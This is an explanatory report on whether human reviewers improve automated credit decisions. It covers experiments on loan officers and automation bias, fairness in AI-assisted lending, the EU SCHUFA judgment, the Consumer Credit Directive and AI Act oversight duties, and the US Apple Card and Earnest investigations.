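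The students in the experiment were guessing maths scores, not assessing loans, and they could not call anyone to check a detail. But the experiment shows why reviewers may not notice a large error. The students saw an estimate and a short profile, and the size of the mistake became clear only when the estimate was compared with the real score. A credit analyst is in a similar position when the model's prediction has high confidence and the file contains nothing odd. By contrast, the evaluators whom Wang and colleagues studied could see a sign of trouble, because the reasons did not fit the recommendation. A lender should therefore not rely on reviewers to catch extreme errors unless something in the file would reveal them. Automatic checks can help with some of these errors, for example by holding any application whose stated income is ten times last year's.

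### What a banker's name adds

Human review can also change how customers respond to a decision. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied investment advice on personal loans with one of Germany's largest savings banks. An AI model produced the advice, and bankers reviewed it and had the final say. The bankers changed the advice significantly, but its average quality stayed about the same.

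The researchers then approached customers in the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer made a first choice, received advice, and made a final choice. The advice came, at random, from either the AI alone or a banker working with the AI. A third group got the joint advice, but with a label that mentioned only the banker.

Customers followed joint advice from a banker and the AI more closely than advice from the AI alone, especially for riskier investments. They followed the joint advice about equally whether or not the label mentioned the AI, so they probably did not think the combination was better than a banker alone. A further online experiment suggested that emotional trust in the adviser was the reason. In this case, customers earned more by following the advice.

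The same trust could make people follow bad advice. Yang and colleagues did not study credit refusals, but an applicant might also be less likely to contest a refusal that carries a loan officer's name, even if the officer changed nothing. That would be an example of Green's concern that human oversight makes flawed systems seem legitimate. A fall in complaints after a lender adds reviewers would therefore not prove that its decisions have improved.

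### What a lender should log

The override rate is the share of reviewed decisions in which the reviewer departs from the model. It is easy to calculate and easy to misread. With the symbols from the test of when a review pays, it is

override rate = p·d + (1−p)·f

Here p is the model's error rate, d is the chance that the reviewer corrects an error, and f is the chance that the reviewer overturns a correct decision. Very different combinations of the three can produce the same rate, as in this invented comparison of two lenders that each review 10,000 decisions.

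| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors before review | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 160 | 120 |
| New errors that reviewers create | 49 | 90 |
| Override rate | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Errors after review | 89 | 970 |

Lender A has a good model and attentive reviewers, while Lender B's reviewers accept nearly everything, including 880 mistakes. An auditor who saw only the override rates could not tell the two lenders apart.

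A better model can make its reviewers less effective. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to stay attentive as AI improves, and tests this with 181 professional recruiters who screened résumés. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, recruiters who trusted a high-performing AI too much did their job less well. If a lender's override rate falls after it upgrades its model, the model may be making fewer errors, reviewers may be paying less attention, or both.

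Approving an applicant whom the model refused carries a different risk from refusing one whom it approved. Assume again that a bad loan costs the lender $3,000 and a good one earns $1,500. An override that approves a loan gains $1,500 if the reviewer is right and loses $3,000 if the reviewer is wrong, so more than two-thirds of these overrides must be right to make money. An override that refuses a loan saves $3,000 if right and gives up $1,500 if wrong, so just over one-third must be right. Both figures leave out the cost of the review and what the loan is worth to the applicant.

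| Model recommends | Reviewer decides | Can the lender see the result? | Share of overrides that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Yes | No override |
| Refuse | Approve | Yes | More than two-thirds |
| Approve | Refuse | No | More than one-third |
| Refuse | Refuse | No | No override |

A lender can therefore check repayment when its reviewers approve applicants the model rejected, but not when they reject applicants the model approved. To learn about the latter, it could follow the model in a small random share of those cases and see whether the borrowers repay. The FDIC manual discourages lending to rejected applicants just to gather data, but this experiment should cost less because the model has already approved these applicants.

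For each case, the log should include the model's original recommendation, the reviewer's decision, the reason for any change, and the later payments. If the reviewer can change the size of a loan, the log should include both the recommended and final amounts. Lu also recommends regularly reviewing the effect of overrides on wrongful approvals and, separately, on wrongful refusals.

Even a complete log does not show what would have happened on the terms the model recommended. To find out, a lender can repeat the slider experiment by giving a random half of its officers wider limits for changing the model's recommendations, then comparing the two groups' profits and defaults. It can also test reviewers' attention directly by mixing old applications with known outcomes into their work, some with deliberately wrong recommendations. The share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch estimates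 d, and their decisions on the correct ones give an estimate of f. Reviewers may be more careful if they suspect a test, so the old applications have to look like new ones.

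## A European Commission experiment on bias and human review

The field experiments measured reviewers' performance mainly by late payments, defaults and profits. A lender can improve on all three and still treat some groups unfairly. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, tested whether human review can prevent discrimination, an assumption behind the EU's AI Act.

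*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for jobs or loans. Some of the professionals received advice from an AI. Automation bias could lead them to accept discriminatory advice, and algorithm aversion could lead them to reject fair advice in favour of the applicants they preferred.

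### Building the applicants and the models

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 528 people from the general population of the two countries to act as applicants. They measured repayment with a trust game. If a banker lent an applicant 100 points, worth €4.30, a project would turn them into 300. Applicants decided how many of the 300 they would pay back, from none to all, and chose 108 on average. For the hiring task, the same people added up as many sums as they could in five minutes.

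The researchers then trained two models for each task to predict which applicants would be in the top 30%. The "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score based on a short questionnaire about motivation and confidence. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers first tried to keep gender and nationality in the fair model and correct for their influence, but could not do this well for both at once, so they removed these two variables.

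In the banking task, the generic AI had a measured accuracy of 91.7% and the fair AI 84.5%. Removing gender and nationality nearly doubled the error rate, from 8.3% to 15.5%. A model that refused everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. Both accuracy figures may be too high because the researchers repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the data and checked them on the rest, but did not keep a separate group of people for a final test.

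### What the professionals saw

Of the professionals, 705 worked in banking. In the lending task, 225 of them had no AI, 239 had the fair AI and 241 had the generic AI. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and had to choose one from each pair. Most pairs differed in gender or in nationality, but not both. The bankers' bonus depended on how much one of their chosen applicants repaid.

Professionals with an AI saw a grade from "− −" to "+ +" for each characteristic and for the applicant overall. In one example, a man got a plus for his gender and a woman got a minus for hers. The researchers produced the grades with LIME, a method that estimates how much each characteristic contributed to a single prediction. They also gave the professionals a clearer warning than most real reviewers get, telling them whether the AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on the generic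 AI could lead them to discriminate.

### What they chose

The professionals without AI already showed some bias. The table gives the estimated change in an applicant's chance of being chosen, from a baseline of 50%, for both tasks combined.

| Difference from the other applicant | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | +4.2 |
| Italian instead of German | −2.8 (not statistically significant) |
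| From a different country than the professional | −3.5 |
| One level more education | +2.6 |
| One level more income | +3.3 |
| One level better interview score | +3.2 |
| One age group older | −1.3 |

Added together, the two nationality estimates imply that German professionals chose an Italian over an otherwise similar German about 44% of the time, compared with about 51% for Italian professionals. The preference for women is surprising because 51% of the professionals had said beforehand that they preferred men. Bankers considered separately showed no significant bias by gender or nationality, so the overall figures may reflect bias in hiring more than in lending.

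The professionals were equally willing to follow either AI, although the researchers had predicted they would follow the fair one more. They didn't follow either very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They also noticed little difference in fairness. On a four-point scale, bankers rated the fair AI only 0.03 points fairer than the generic one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

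Gaudeul and colleagues present the effects on discrimination in charts, not a table of coefficients. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals remained biased against Italians. With the generic AI, male professionals switched from favouring women to favouring men, and the bias against Italians grew. The effect on nationality is better supported, because when the researchers separated the grades, the nationality grade clearly shifted choices towards Germans, while the gender grade had only a marginal effect.

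Human review therefore did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. It probably reduced discrimination compared with applying the AI's recommendations automatically, because the AI would nearly always have picked the man in otherwise equal pairs. But the professionals did this by ignoring most of the AI's advice, including the useful part.

| Average repayment per 100 points lent | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
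|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

The bankers did no better than random choice. By these figures, a lender that always followed the fair AI would have earned more than the bankers did in any group. Removing gender and nationality lowered the AI's result by 4.9 points, less than the 7.7 points that bankers with the fair AI lost by not following it. But the gains from following either AI are probably overstated, because the models were trained on the same 528 people they assessed.

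Gaudeul and colleagues also tested Khan's (2023) concern that even an unbiased AI could make discrimination more precise. Suppose a banker picks the man unless the woman is better by at least two points, and her true quality is 7 while his is 6. The banker would pick the man if given the exact numbers, but without them might rate her at 8 and him at 5, and pick her. In the experiment, the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about equally with and without an AI. This is only weak evidence against the concern, because an AI cannot make people's discrimination much more precise if they hardly use it.

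### Whose interests the reviewers served

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals afterwards. Most did not know whether their employer had an organised way to prevent discrimination. They generally put the employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. One German participant said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some participants would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted company strategy.

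They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on how their decisions had turned out. Without either, a reviewer relies mostly on company policy and personal preference. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

Many interviewees thought that people were better than the AI at seeing how an applicant's characteristics fit together. The display had encouraged this belief by grading each characteristic separately, although the model combined them. In Liu's study, however, the loan officers were worse than the model at seeing how characteristics fit together.

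### How far this applies to lending

In the trust game, applicants could always afford to repay, so whether they did depended on their willingness. Real borrowers often default because they lose their income or their costs rise. The bankers also risked only a few euros. They could not question applicants or obtain information the AI lacked, so the experiment gave them little chance to show the main advantage that reviewers have.

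The experiment also made the professionals choose between two applicants, whereas a loan officer can usually approve two good applicants or refuse two bad ones. The two applicants often differed visibly in gender or nationality, so the forced choice may have made bias easier to detect than in ordinary lending, or made the professionals more careful to avoid it.

### Why removing gender may not be enough

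*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows mathematically why a reviewer can keep a biased belief about men and women when using a model that ignores gender. The reviewer cannot learn from the model's output whether men and women really differ.

Suppose a banker expects men to repay 100 points and women 80, but both actually repay 100. A gender-blind model predicts 100 for everyone. The banker had expected an average of 90, so she concludes she was too pessimistic and raises both estimates by 10. She now expects 110 from men and 90 from women, and the gap is still 20. If the model separately predicted 100 for men and 100 for women, and she trusted those predictions, the gap would disappear.

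Gillis and colleagues found a similar pattern in a lab experiment in which participants estimated people's scores on a maths test. When participants saw an average for men and women combined, they rated women lower overall, although women had done better. When they saw separate averages, the gap was indistinguishable from zero. The gap seemed to arise because participants misunderstood how education related to scores for each gender, rather than because they tended to rate women below men with similar profiles. The researchers call these results preliminary.

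This could explain why the JRC's fair AI left German professionals' nationality bias unchanged, but not why the gender gap closed. It does not mean that credit models should generally use gender, because separate predictions for men and women can pass on any past discrimination reflected in the data and may be illegal. But a lender that has removed gender from its model still has to check the final decisions.

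### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Another possible safeguard is a referral band, which sends cases to a human reviewer when the model is uncertain. HIIG considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* examines what happens when a model is uncertain about some groups more often than others.

The paper measures uncertainty with entropy. If q is the model's estimate of the chance that an applicant will repay, then

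H = −q·log₂(q) − (1−q)·log₂(1−q)

H is 0 when q is 0% or 100%, and 1 when q is 50%. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, the lender would treat every applicant with an estimated chance between about 32% and 68% as uncertain.

Although the threshold is the same for everyone, it may affect groups differently. If a model has learned from few borrowers in a group, or if the group's credit histories are incomplete, more of its estimates for that group may fall in the uncertain range. *Unequal Uncertainty* distinguishes two ways to handle these cases. The lender can withhold the prediction and have a loan officer decide without it, or show the prediction with a warning flag.

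Withholding the prediction sends more applicants from the group with little data through a slower process that depends on which officer they get. It may also lead to more wrong decisions, depending on the officers, as in this invented example with 1,000 applicants from each group.

| | Group with ample data | Group with little data |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain cases | 100 | 300 |
| Errors if the model decides them (40% wrong) | 40 | 120 |
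| Errors if weak reviewers decide them (45% wrong) | 45 | 135 |
| Errors if good reviewers decide them (30% wrong) | 30 | 90 |

Weak reviewers add 15 errors in the group with little data and 5 in the other group, while good reviewers prevent 30 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. The quality of review therefore matters more for the group with little data. Even with good reviewers, three times as many people in that group have to wait as in the other.

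With a warning flag, the officer still sees the prediction, and there are four possible outcomes.

| Uncertain prediction | Officer's decision | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Agrees and refuses | The officer ignores the warning and passes on the model's bias |
| Low risk | Overrides and refuses | The officer's prejudice or distrust of the model costs the applicant a loan |
| Low risk | Agrees and lends | The applicant cannot repay and is worse off later |
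| High risk | Overrides and lends | The officer makes exceptions mainly for people who already have an advantage |

The main concern in *Unequal Uncertainty* is that an officer will refuse an applicant the model rated low risk, who would have got the loan without the review. The officer may have information the model lacks, but may also treat the uncertainty warning as a reason to refuse. Members of a group face this risk more often if the model is uncertain about them more often.

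The case for human review is strongest when an officer approves someone the model rated high risk. If the model is uncertain only because it has seen few similar borrowers, an officer who understands the applicant's circumstances can correct it. But the paper cites research by Angelova and colleagues in which only a small minority of decision-makers could recognise such cases and do better than the model. Nobody has found a reliable way to identify these people in advance, so a lender cannot assume its officers are among them.

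Under the UK's Equality Act, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that withholding predictions is harder to justify than flagging them, because it discards information and puts applicants through different processes. This legal argument does not show that flags improve decisions. Officers may ignore flags, especially if they see too many.

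A lender can first check whether the model's uncertainty is justified. If the model gives applicants a 60% chance of repaying, about 60% of them should repay in each group. If 80% of them repay in one group, the model is underrating that group, and correcting the model may move many of the group's members out of the uncertain range. This check leaves out applicants the lender refused.

The lender also needs to count the four outcomes separately for each group, not just the overrides. Suppose officers override the model for 20 of every 100 flagged applicants in each of two groups. In the first group, 15 of the overrides are approvals and 5 are refusals, while in the second these numbers are reversed. The override rates are identical, but human review adds ten loans per 100 flagged applicants in the first group and removes ten in the second.

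## The SCHUFA judgment and the right to human review in Europe

When a loan officer signs every refusal but almost always follows the credit score, it is debatable whether the officer or the scoring software made the decision. The answer matters legally in the European Union because its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that software makes alone. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), addressed the question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. It held that a credit bureau's score can itself be the decision, even if it is a bank that then refuses the loan.

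### A refused loan and a score of 85.96%

SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, holds records on 67.9 million people and handles about 320,000 credit inquiries a day, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. In July 2018, a woman known in the case as OQ applied for a €5,000 loan from TeamBank. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, using a scorecard made specially for TeamBank's loans. The bank read this as a "significantly increased to high risk" and refused her the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments.

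OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score and told it to erase data she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of Hesse, SCHUFA's home state, rejected her complaint. She went to the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

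The Wiesbaden court had noticed a gap in the law. If the bank alone makes the decision, SCHUFA does not have to explain the score, and the bank cannot explain it because it does not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

The CJEU closed this gap by interpreting "decision" broadly. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The CJEU found that calculating a score can be a decision and that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect was significant because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

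### What Article 22 allows

Article 22 is a general prohibition, so it protects applicants even if they have not objected. It has three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide alone if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards; or
- the person has explicitly consented.

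Under any of these exceptions, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

Article 22 therefore does not require a person to take part in every loan decision. A lender that relies on an exception can automate its refusals if it has people who can reconsider them on request, which costs much less than reviewing every file.

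SCHUFA was not the lender, so the dispute depended on whether national law authorised its scoring. German law regulated how companies used scores but not how bureaus produced them, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this was enough. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but noted that without a valid legal basis SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition.

Germany has since added a new Section 37a to its Federal Data Protection Act, and the section takes effect in November 2026. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) describes it in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) as the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring. According to vzbv, when a score is decisive for a contract, people have the right to obtain human review, state their view and contest the decision.

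### When staff sign every refusal

Suppose a bank clerk refuses everyone whose SCHUFA score is below the cut-off and signs each refusal. Before the judgment, the bank could argue that a person had made the decision. Lawyers had long worried about the word "solely" in Article 22, as the London barristers' chambers Cloisters notes in *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. Since the judgment, Article 22 covers the score even if a clerk signs the refusal.

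The CJEU ruled on the bureau's score. It did not decide whether the bank's own refusal was also an automated decision, or consider a bank that calculates its scores itself. Its reasoning probably matters for such a bank too, because the judges wanted to stop companies from avoiding Article 22 by splitting a decision into steps. A bank that hires someone to confirm whatever its own model recommends would be doing something similar.

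TeamBank requested a score for every application and used it at several stages, though it argued that the score was only one factor, alongside income and existing debts. The Wiesbaden court found this use enough for Article 22 to apply, PPC Land reports. The judges reasoned that a lender with its own scorecard would inevitably give it substantial weight.

Other German courts disagree about how much an applicant has to prove. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes the split:

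| Court | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leipzig Regional Court, May 2024 | A general risk that the score determines decisions is enough | Banned the automated scoring |
| Bamberg Regional Court, March 2025 | Banks' letters and the sale of scores show that the score is decisive | Banned the automated scoring and awarded €1,000 |
| Bayreuth Regional Court, April 2025 | The score is presumed decisive unless SCHUFA shows otherwise | Awarded €3,000 for several violations |
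| Higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg, February and June 2025 | The applicant must show that the score determined the particular decision | Rejected the claims |

SCHUFA said it would appeal the three regional court judgments. The higher courts' standard is hard for applicants to meet because they usually cannot see how the bank weighed the score. Applicants who fail to meet it can also be denied an explanation. In a case published by the Bavarian legal database Gesetze Bayern (2025), a court held that a bureau does not have to explain its scoring logic if Article 22 does not apply.

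PayTechLaw warns that lenders who refuse everyone with a low score risk triggering Article 22. To avoid this, a lender must show that it assessed the whole application and that the score played only a supporting role. It should record how much weight it gave the score and what any human reviewer did.

Neither the override rate nor the share of low-scoring applicants a lender refuses shows how well its staff review applications. A lender should therefore not tell staff to disagree with the score more often just to look independent. Notes on what the reviewer read, asked and changed would be better evidence.

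### What the applicant must be able to understand

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for it. The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman, CK, whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. But the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK suggested that her credit standing was very good. Dun & Bradstreet said only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

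An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted CK to receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. The judges suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

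In a hypothetical case, a bureau tells an applicant that her score was 86 because she had made six credit enquiries in a year, and that with two it would have been 93. If she made only two, she can ask the bureau to correct the error. If she made six because she was comparing mortgage offers, she can explain this to the lender. The explanation gives her something specific to contest, although it does not show whether counting enquiries is fair.

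A company that wants to keep information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law may not impose a general rule excluding trade secrets from the right of access.

The Wiesbaden court applied these principles to OQ's case in late 2025, more than seven years after TeamBank refused her. It held that SCHUFA must identify the data it used, rank the factors by their influence, and explain how changes to them would have altered the score. SCHUFA must also explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk, but it may keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. The court gave permission to appeal against its ruling.

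SCHUFA had already announced a simpler score in April 2025 that reduces more than 250 possible factors to 12. PwC Legal lists them, including the age of the oldest credit card, the number of current accounts and the number of recent credit enquiries. Consumers can add up the points themselves, which makes mistakes in the data easier to find. However, the score can still overstate the risk of lending to someone, even if that person understands exactly how it works.

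### Fines for missing explanations

In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company. According to the authority's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025), the company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing, with no human involvement. When the customers asked for reasons, the company did not give them enough information. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its procedures, and the company accepted the fine.

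The Berlin authority had fined a bank €300,000 for a similar failure two years earlier, as it announced in *Computer sagt Nein* (2023). Both authorities penalised a lack of transparency, and neither fine establishes how good a human review has to be. An authority can much more easily check whether a company answered a customer's request than whether the refusal was right.

Authorities can also stop the scoring itself. In September 2025, the Austrian authority ruled that the credit bureau KSV1870 had broken Article 22 by automatically scoring a customer whom an energy supplier then rejected. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that the authority immediately restricted the bureau's processing and ordered both companies to disclose more information, so the supplier could not leave the explanation entirely to the bureau.

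### A right that does not depend on the word "solely"

From 20 November 2026, borrowers will have a broader right under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The consumer can then demand human intervention from the lender, which includes the right to:

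- receive a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing;
- express a view; and
- ask the lender to review the assessment and its decision on the loan.

The word "involves" extends the directive to decisions that Article 22 may not cover. The applicant in the first section, for example, had a score of 665, and her file went to a credit analyst. If the analyst refuses her, the lender can argue that a person made the decision and that Article 22 does not apply. Under the directive, she can still demand an explanation and a review, because software processed her data as part of the assessment. She does not have to prove that the lender relied strongly on the score.

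The directive also requires the lender to do the explaining, so a bank that buys scores will need enough information from the bureau to explain them. Its reviewers need the same information, because someone who sees only "85.96%" cannot tell whether the score contains a mistake.

The consumer has to ask for the explanation, whereas US lenders must state their specific reasons when they refuse credit. People who know their rights and are confident enough to argue with a bank are more likely to ask, and they are not necessarily the people the software misjudges most often. A lender that reviews only contested refusals should therefore check a random sample of the uncontested ones.

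Member states must put the directive into national law, and Germany's new rules apply from the same date. According to PayTechLaw, these rules may also create duties for shops that let customers pay later or in instalments. Such shops may have to assess creditworthiness, so even small purchases could lead to requests for human review. Section 37a, which takes effect in the same month, is narrower because it gives a right to review only when the score is decisive.

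### Human oversight under the AI Act

While the GDPR and the directive give applicants rights, the EU's AI Act places duties on AI providers and on the organisations that use their systems. It classes AI systems that assess the creditworthiness of people, rather than companies, as high-risk. These duties were to start in August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26(2), the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A lender can meet these requirements without having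 a person approve each loan.

The AI Act generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it may not cover many of the rule-based credit checks at German banks. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, covers automated processing of any kind.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. To prove that a reviewer relied too much on the software, an authority would need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. That is difficult or impossible to establish for many decisions, such as credit refusals, which leave no repayment record.

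They also point out that the duty falls on the wrong organisation. Automation bias depends partly on how the software presents its output, which the AI provider can change, for example by adding a warning to the screen. But it also depends on the reviewers' motivation and on how their employer organises the work, including how much time they have to read each file, which the provider cannot change.

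Even a clear warning may have little effect. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one despite a warning about discrimination.

A reasonable reply is that an authority can check whether reviewers are able to do their job, even if it cannot establish the right answer in each case. An inspector could ask a bank for evidence on several points:

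| Question | Evidence | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reviewer competent? | Training records, and results on old files with known outcomes | The reviewer misses obvious errors in test files |
| Does the reviewer have authority? | Written powers, and examples of reversed decisions | Every reversal needs a manager's approval |
| Does the reviewer have enough time? | Number of files per day, and time spent on each | A clerk signs 240 refusals in an eight-hour day |
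| Does the reviewer have enough information? | A copy of what the reviewer sees | The screen shows only a score |

The inspector can conclude that the review is inadequate without knowing whether any of the 240 refusals was wrong, because the clerk in the third row has two minutes per file. The test files in the first row also partly answer the objection, because the bank already knows how those loans turned out.

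Reviews can pass these checks without improving decisions. The loan officers in Zhejiang would probably have passed most of the checks, yet many of their changes reduced estimated profit. A lender can therefore use the checks to identify reviews that are unlikely to work, but still needs to measure the results of the others.

### Companies and sole traders

Much of the evidence about reviewers comes from business lending, but most of these European rights protect people, not companies. A sole trader, who runs a business without forming a company, falls in between.

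| Rule | Private borrower | Sole trader borrowing for the business | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Protected from 20 November 2026 | Not protected | Not protected |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Covered from 2 December 2027 | Covered from 2 December 2027 | Not covered by the credit scoring category |

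The GDPR protects sole traders because data about the business are usually also data about its owner. The directive does not protect them when they borrow for the business, because it defines a consumer as someone acting outside their trade, business or profession. A self-employed plumber therefore has the right to a review under the directive when borrowing for a family holiday, but not when borrowing for a work van. For the van, the plumber would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and might have to show that the score determined the refusal.

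If a bank uses an owner's personal score to assess a company's application, the owner may have rights over that score, but this does not give the company a right to human review of the loan decision. SCHUFA also keeps records on 6 million businesses, and those that are companies cannot use Article 22 to challenge their scores.

The same distinction applies when firms compete for contracts. If purchasing software rejects a self-employed cleaner based on an automated assessment of her reliability, she could try to invoke Article 22. She would have to show that losing the contract affected her significantly, for example because it would have provided most of her income. If the same software rejected a cleaning company, the company could not invoke Article 22, even if it lost more money.

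## Apple Card and Earnest: two investigations of credit decisions in the United States

European rights to human review mostly do not cover companies. The main US law against credit discrimination, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), covers business loans as well as personal ones. It requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, but not to have a person review the refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the details in Regulation B (12 CFR Part 1002).

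Two states have investigated how lenders apply such rules to automated decisions. New York found no unlawful discrimination in the Apple Card but criticised how customers were treated. Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest over alleged failures by both its software and its underwriters.

### Different limits for husbands and wives

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in 2019, and Goldman made the credit decisions. Three months later, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. Banking Dive reports that the couple filed joint tax returns and that she had the higher credit score. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a tenfold gap between his own limit and his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets. According to PaymentsJournal, he added, "Hard to get to a human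 for a correction".

New York's Department of Financial Services analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state, read thousands of pages of records, and interviewed applicants and witnesses. In March 2021, it reported no evidence of deliberate discrimination or of disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Women and men with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. According to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021), the bank could identify the factors behind its decisions, such as credit scores, income, debts and missed payments.

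Spouses who share all their money can still have different credit records. The head of the department, Linda Lacewell, pointed to people who are authorised users on a spouse's card and wrongly assume that they have the same credit profile as the spouse. If a husband has held the couple's cards and mortgage in his own name for 15 years, the data used by a model may show a long borrowing record for him and very little for his wife, even if she paid half of every bill.

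If women more often have thin credit records because accounts are in their husbands' names, their average credit limits could be lower than men's even though the model treats similar records alike. Comparing women and men with similar records cannot show whether that difference is fair.

The department also found that poor customer service and a perceived lack of transparency had undermined trust. Goldman had made approved applicants wait six months before appealing their credit terms, a policy it changed after the investigation began. The bank also re-examined some wives' files and raised their limits to match their husbands', according to DP Tribune's *New York's Department of Financial Services says Apple Card program didn't violate*. The increases show that a second review could change the result, but they do not prove that the original limits were wrong, because the bank was under public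 pressure.

An employee who cannot see why a model set a limit, and has no power to change it, can only repeat the decision, so speaking to that employee does not give the customer a review. Even a model that does not discriminate can produce a wrong decision if another person's missed payment is recorded in the customer's file. Under the old policy, such a mistake might have gone uncorrected for six months.

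### The allegations against Earnest

In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans. The settlement document, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, contains allegations, not findings. Earnest denies the allegations and denies breaking any law, and it settled before any court ruled on them.

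Some of the allegations concern people overruling the model. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation, but until 2018 underwriters could change the decision and the interest rate on their own. They had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no instructions for weighing them and no set way of recording exceptions. For example, an underwriter could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances allegedly got different results.

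Other allegations concern the software. Until September 2017, the refinancing model used the Cohort Default Rate, a federal measure of the average rate of loan defaults at each college. An applicant who had never missed a payment could therefore lose points because others from the same college had defaulted. The Attorney General alleged that the variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones.

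Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident with a green card. Earnest applied this rule before the full application, so it refused these people without assessing whether they could repay.

### When a model learns from its underwriters

In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Attorney General's office says that Earnest trained its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". People chose the refinancing model's variables and weights because they expected them to predict default, but Earnest allegedly had no firm procedure for checking whether the variables and weights did so. It then allegedly designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate the refinancing decisions.

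Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, of whom 80 would repay. Underwriters favour graduates of well-known colleges and approve 75 applicants in the first group but only 55 in the second, which has fewer such graduates. A model trained to predict the underwriters' decisions will learn to favour the same colleges and approve about as many applicants in each group. If the developers measure the model's accuracy by how often it agrees with the underwriters, it will appear highly accurate. A reviewer who also prefers well-known colleges is unlikely to object.

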